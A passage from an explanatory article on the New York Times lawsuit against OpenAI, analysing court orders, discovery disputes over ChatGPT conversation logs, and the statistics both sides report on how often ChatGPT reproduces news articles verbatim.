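OpenAI's best complaint about the Times's conduct is that the newspaper kept the results to itself. The company says the Times mentioned regurgitation during their negotiations but repeatedly refused to share examples, even though OpenAI had promised to investigate and fix any problem. Security testers usually tell the maker when they find a flaw, so withholding the examples slightly weakens any claim by the Times that it was testing. But the Times was collecting evidence for a possible claim and had no obvious duty to help OpenAI make a fix that would have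 made the evidence harder to reproduce.

### What became of the accusation in court

Stein issued his opinion on the motion to dismiss on 4 April 2025. He dismissed some of the claims but let the contributory infringement claim go ahead, finding it plausible that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that users were infringing. The examples had made the allegation believable enough to investigate, but Stein could not settle at that stage whether the Times had obtained them fairly.

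OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which the company keeps updating, lists another order, of 6 August 2026, in which the court "once again dismissed claims". The publishers' claims over both training and outputs were still pending that autumn. On the same page, OpenAI accuses the Times of going to "elaborate lengths" to "manufacture forced regurgitation", but no longer uses the word "hack".

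The best evidence of how the Times made Exhibit J would be the complete set of prompts, with the settings and the failures. OpenAI should once have had much of this, because it says the Times used the API. The publishers say in their sanctions motion that OpenAI has since destroyed virtually all of its API logs. If they are right, OpenAI may have only what it saved from its early search to prove its own figure. OpenAI accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how extensively Times staff used OpenAI's models.

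On 3 March 2026, two years after telling the court how many attempts the exhibit had taken, OpenAI asked Wang to order the Times to produce the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit. It also asked to question the consultant under oath, Bloomberg Law reported. This suggests that OpenAI lacked a full account of what it had called a hack. It doesn't show that OpenAI invented the number of attempts, since logs might show how many requests someone sent but not why the Times chose these articles or how it picked the results.

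The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which follows Wang's orders closely, had listed no decision on the request by June 2026. The records would show how many articles the Times tried and whether it used a system prompt. Without them, OpenAI remains the only source for the figure of "tens of thousands of attempts."

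## How often ChatGPT repeats news articles

Exhibit J includes no count of failures, but both sides have since run tests that count them. Most of the public figures, including those for the tests by the publishers' experts, come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Redactions hide much of each side's best evidence, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, so OpenAI's summary of the publishers' tests is hard to check.

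### Real conversations

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the asserted works and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or 1.2 per million. If the conversations were a fair random sample and the search reliably detected verbatim copying, the true rate is probably between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million, which is low enough to call such copying rare.

OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. The table shows how many cases each rate would mean if the expert had searched 20 million conversations, or all 108 million that the experts had in total.

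| Expert hired by | Cases per million | In 20 million | In 108 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 24 | 130 |
| The Times and Daily News group | 1.1 | 22 | 119 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.2 | 4 | 22 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.08 | 1.6 | 9 |
| The Intercept | 0.02 | 0.4 | 2 |

The Intercept's rate would mean 0.4 of a case in the 20 million conversations, so it must come from a larger set. The Times and Daily News rate almost certainly doesn't come from all 108 million, because the parties' opening expert reports identified only 68 alleged cases in total. The experts evidently searched different sets of conversations, and presumably each looked for their own client's articles, so the five rates don't confirm a single result.

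The longest verbatim runs that OpenAI mentioned were 29 and 43 words, a sentence or two, compared with 345 words in Exhibit J. Where OpenAI gives these rates, it does not say how long a run had to be to count. A low minimum would include stock phrases and famous quotations, while a high one would miss an article that the model had copied with occasional words changed.

The publishers' published definitions of a match are for deciding which articles appear in the defendants' datasets. PPC Land reports that the Times and the Daily News group count an article only if 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Ziff Davis requires 95% of the words for an exact match. For a revised version, it requires 80% of the words, and the two texts must share more than half of their combined distinct words. A 43-word passage from a full-length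 article would fail both tests, so the dataset counts don't measure regurgitation.

OpenAI's expert also reviewed the 68 alleged cases and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. OpenAI uses this to answer the claim that it concealed infringement by removing copyright notices. The finding is less helpful to OpenAI on market harm, because a user who knows the text comes from a particular newspaper might well have read it there otherwise.

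The rate in the book authors' cases is of the same order of magnitude. OpenAI puts it at no more than 0.7 per million, with usually a few dozen words repeated at a time, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

### Rare among which conversations?

Most people who use ChatGPT want help with something like an email or code, and those conversations lower the rate at which it repeats news articles. In its November 2025 objection to handing over 20 million conversations, OpenAI (2025) told the court the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the claims about outputs, which leaves fewer than 2,000.

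In 2025, the publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant, which is 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. If all 24 verbatim cases are among these, they make up between 2% and 12% of the relevant conversations.

This is only a rough illustration, because the publishers made the estimate before OpenAI had produced the sample, and a conversation could be relevant because ChatGPT summarized an article or fetched one with Browse. Still, 1.2 per million is the chance that a conversation on any topic contains a verbatim passage. A publisher worried about readers who use ChatGPT for news would want the chance for those readers' conversations, which could easily be ten thousand times higher.

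The publishers say OpenAI has stored tens of billions of conversations in compressed form. At 1.2 per million, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 cases of verbatim repetition. If most were only a sentence or two long, they would hardly hurt a newspaper with more than 12 million subscribers, though some might still infringe copyright.

### Tests that went looking for the articles

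OpenAI's expert also tested the models directly, in one study prompting them about 710 randomly chosen articles at issue in the case. None of the more than 68,000 outputs he collected, nearly 100 per article, contained regurgitated text.

Zero out of 710 is good evidence that regurgitation is uncommon under such prompts, but the total number of articles ChatGPT would regurgitate could still be large. By the usual statistical rule, zero in 710 is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.4%, or some 45,000 of the 10.8 million articles. Many of the 710 were also unlikely to have been memorized. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts contend that only 6.3 million of the asserted works went into training, so around 300 of the 710 may never have been in the training data. OpenAI also says two-thirds of the Times's works date from before 1981. A random sample from that archive will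 mostly contain articles that few websites have copied, and a model is more likely to memorize text that has been widely copied.

In his other study, the expert tried to get ChatGPT to reproduce news articles. He chose one article from each of 19 outlets and used more than 9,400 prompts, around 500 per article, with techniques that OpenAI says no ordinary user would think of. ChatGPT produced 2.3% of the text on average.

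The 2.3% average over 19 articles could come from one article that was about 44% memorized (19 × 2.3%) and 18 that weren't memorized at all. Because the sample has one article per outlet, only one of the 19 is from the Times, although the Times owns more than half of the asserted works.

Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis ran a far larger test. By OpenAI's account, they used more than 250 million prompts, GPT models that the public cannot use, and settings available only through the API. They extracted partial text from fewer than 2.6% of the works their clients sued over, and on average under 4.4% of the text of those works.

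The 2.6% that OpenAI presents as a small share would be about 280,000 of the 10.8 million asserted works, or about 157,000 of the Times's six million. These are upper limits, since OpenAI says "less than" 2.6%. But if the experts didn't test every article, the untested ones would count as not repeated, and the true share would be higher. If only 6.3 million articles were in the training data, 280,000 would be about 4.5% of them.

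An average of 4.4% is 44 words of a 1,000-word article, which most readers would not accept in place of the article. But again, the average could result from very different amounts for different articles. In the most extreme case, about 12,000 of the 280,000 articles would have come out whole and the rest barely at all. The real distribution is surely less extreme, and it would be more useful to the court than the average.

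The 2.6% figure also helps explain why we can learn so little from the test on 19 articles. If 2.6% of articles can be partly extracted, a random selection of 19 has about a 60% chance of including none of them.

### The dispute over the 20 million conversations

OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations. The publishers say they asked for a sample of 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step.

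OpenAI then objected to producing all 20 million conversations, citing its users' privacy. The five groups, which use the name News Plaintiffs in court, called this a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI's first version, delivered in December, had more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a cleaner version on 22 January, a week before the exchange of evidence closed.

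In July 2026 The New York Times and the other publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They say OpenAI kept deleting conversations after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them, and that about 10% of the sample consists of replacements. OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because they had been deleted by the time it came to produce them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Those 731,402 are under 4% of the sample, so the publishers' 10% looks rounded up.

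The replacements alone are unlikely to have changed the result much. For the true count to be 240 instead of 24, the roughly two million missing conversations would have needed to contain 216 verbatim cases, 90 times the rate in the sample. Conversations that OpenAI deleted before anyone drew the sample, such as those that users had erased or had held in ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" mode, are harder to account for. People trying to get around a paywall may be more likely than others to erase their chats. Redactions in the motion hide what share of all conversations had been deleted.

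The publishers' most serious complaint is that the deletions and replacements left too few Browse conversations in the sample. Their expert reached this conclusion, though the figures are again redacted. Such a sample could measure memorization fairly well but understate how often users saw copied paragraphs. The publishers also say that redactions remaining in the sample cover some of their names and web domains, which makes their articles harder to search for.

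OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. It also argued that the publishers were presenting routine practice in a large lawsuit as misconduct, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

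Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March, and the July motion was still pending when the parties sought summary judgment in September. The publishers ask the court to exclude the sample, to find that the output logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles in answers, and to forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise. Such a finding would bind the parties as a penalty for lost evidence, but it wouldn't be a measurement of how often ChatGPT repeats articles.

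### Project Giraffe and the older conversations

OpenAI had itself been studying regurgitation, in an internal effort called Project Giraffe. The publishers say the work began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's launch, and produced a regurgitation filter. The staff built tools to search the training data for the publishers' articles, strip personal details from conversations and run tests on those conversations. By June 2023 they had collected 78 million conversations.

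Much of this came out in April 2026, when OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco testified for a second time. Wang had ordered the second session after finding that OpenAI's objections and Monaco's answers had frustrated the first. According to the publishers, OpenAI had told the court for two years that it had no practical way to search its logs for their articles, and Monaco's testimony contradicts that. OpenAI's lawyers had said that Giraffe was meant to answer a different but closely related question.

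The project's results are blacked out. According to the publishers, OpenAI made collections of Times text, then kept the passages it judged likely to be regurgitated and dropped those below a threshold. The amount of text left would be OpenAI's own estimate of how much Times text its models might repeat. Wang has refused, for now, to make OpenAI produce or list evaluations it carried out after the lawsuit began.

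Bloomberg Law reported that Wang's March 2026 order covered 88 million pre-filter logs. That total matches the 78 million conversations plus a further set of 10 million that the publishers describe. OpenAI had argued that these logs were merely copies from the same pool as the 20 million. In May it said the 78 million had been available to the publishers since April 2025, on the machine where they inspected training data. The publishers replied that OpenAI had either overlooked the set or buried it.

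In the public numbers, regurgitation appears less common in the logs from before the filter, though it should be more common there. The experts identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million logs, which combine the 20 million with 88 million older ones. If the 68 include OpenAI's 24, the older logs yielded at most 44, or 0.5 per million, less than half the rate in the 20 million. The difference may be due to Browse, since the older logs contain no Browse conversations. The experts may also have searched the older logs less thoroughly or used a stricter definition. Without knowing the reason, it isn't possible to say how much the filter reduced regurgitation.

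### Studies from outside the case

Academic researchers choose the text and test the model directly, so they don't have to sample users' conversations. The strongest recent results are for books. In the 2026 tests by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced far less of the first Harry Potter novel than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, although a refusal to output the text doesn't show how much of the book the model had stored.

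Although the 4% extracted from GPT-4.1 is close to the 4.4% from the publishers' test, 4% of that novel is around 3,000 words, which is longer than most newspaper articles. If models memorize articles as unevenly as the books that Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested in 2025, a random sample will make memorization look nonexistent, while a hand-picked one like Exhibit J will make it look universal. Neither study gives a rate for news articles.

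The publishers and authors can no longer use one of the studies they had cited. OpenAI says that plaintiffs' counsel funded the study without disclosing it, that the court granted OpenAI's motion of 23 September 2026 to strike it, and that the plaintiffs withdrew it. The order is dated 6 October. In its account, OpenAI doesn't name the study or say what the study measured, so it may have had nothing to do with regurgitation.

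### The comparison with Google Books

In its legal argument, OpenAI uses these rates mainly to compare its case with the Google Books case. The plaintiffs' researchers in that case extracted 16% of a book from Google's snippets, and the appeals court still found fair use. The court accepted that snippets might cost authors some sales, but held that market harm had to be "meaningful or significant". OpenAI argues that 4.4% is well below 16%, and that Google displayed its snippets on purpose, whereas ChatGPT is designed not to display protected text.

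The comparison could favour OpenAI even more, because the 4.4% covers only the articles that yielded some text. Averaged over all the asserted works of the publishers in the test, the figure would be about 0.1%. But Google controlled which snippets a searcher could see and kept them short and scattered. OpenAI has no such control over what its models memorize, and a memorized passage can run for several paragraphs, as in Exhibit J. News articles also tend to put the most important facts first, so a short extract from the top may satisfy a reader, while scattered fragments making up 16% of a book would not. OpenAI would answer that such a reader wanted only the facts, which copyright does not protect.

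OpenAI also hired the economist Avi Goldfarb, who compared individual users' behaviour and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. He had too little data to do this for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he looked at their overall traffic instead. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized his analysis but offered none of their own. The publishers do point to Microsoft's internal records. According to PPC Land, these show that people click through to the publishers' sites less often from the Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search, but the size of the drop is redacted.

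The publishers' reply, as PayAuthors summarizes it, mostly addresses the copying itself rather than the percentages. They stress that OpenAI copied whole articles, and say the defendants' own experts admit the models could have learned to generalize without news content. On that view, the copying lacked a justification no matter how little of the text later reached users.

They also argue that AI-written news can damage their market even if it copies none of their text. PPC Land reports their estimate that generating a million 500-word articles through OpenAI's API would cost about $6,800. The theory, known as market dilution, comes from a judge's opinion in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 California case that Meta won. OpenAI considers *Kadrey* a precedent in its favor, and says the *Google Books* decision already rules out any claim for readers lost because they can get facts, which copyright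 doesn't protect, elsewhere.
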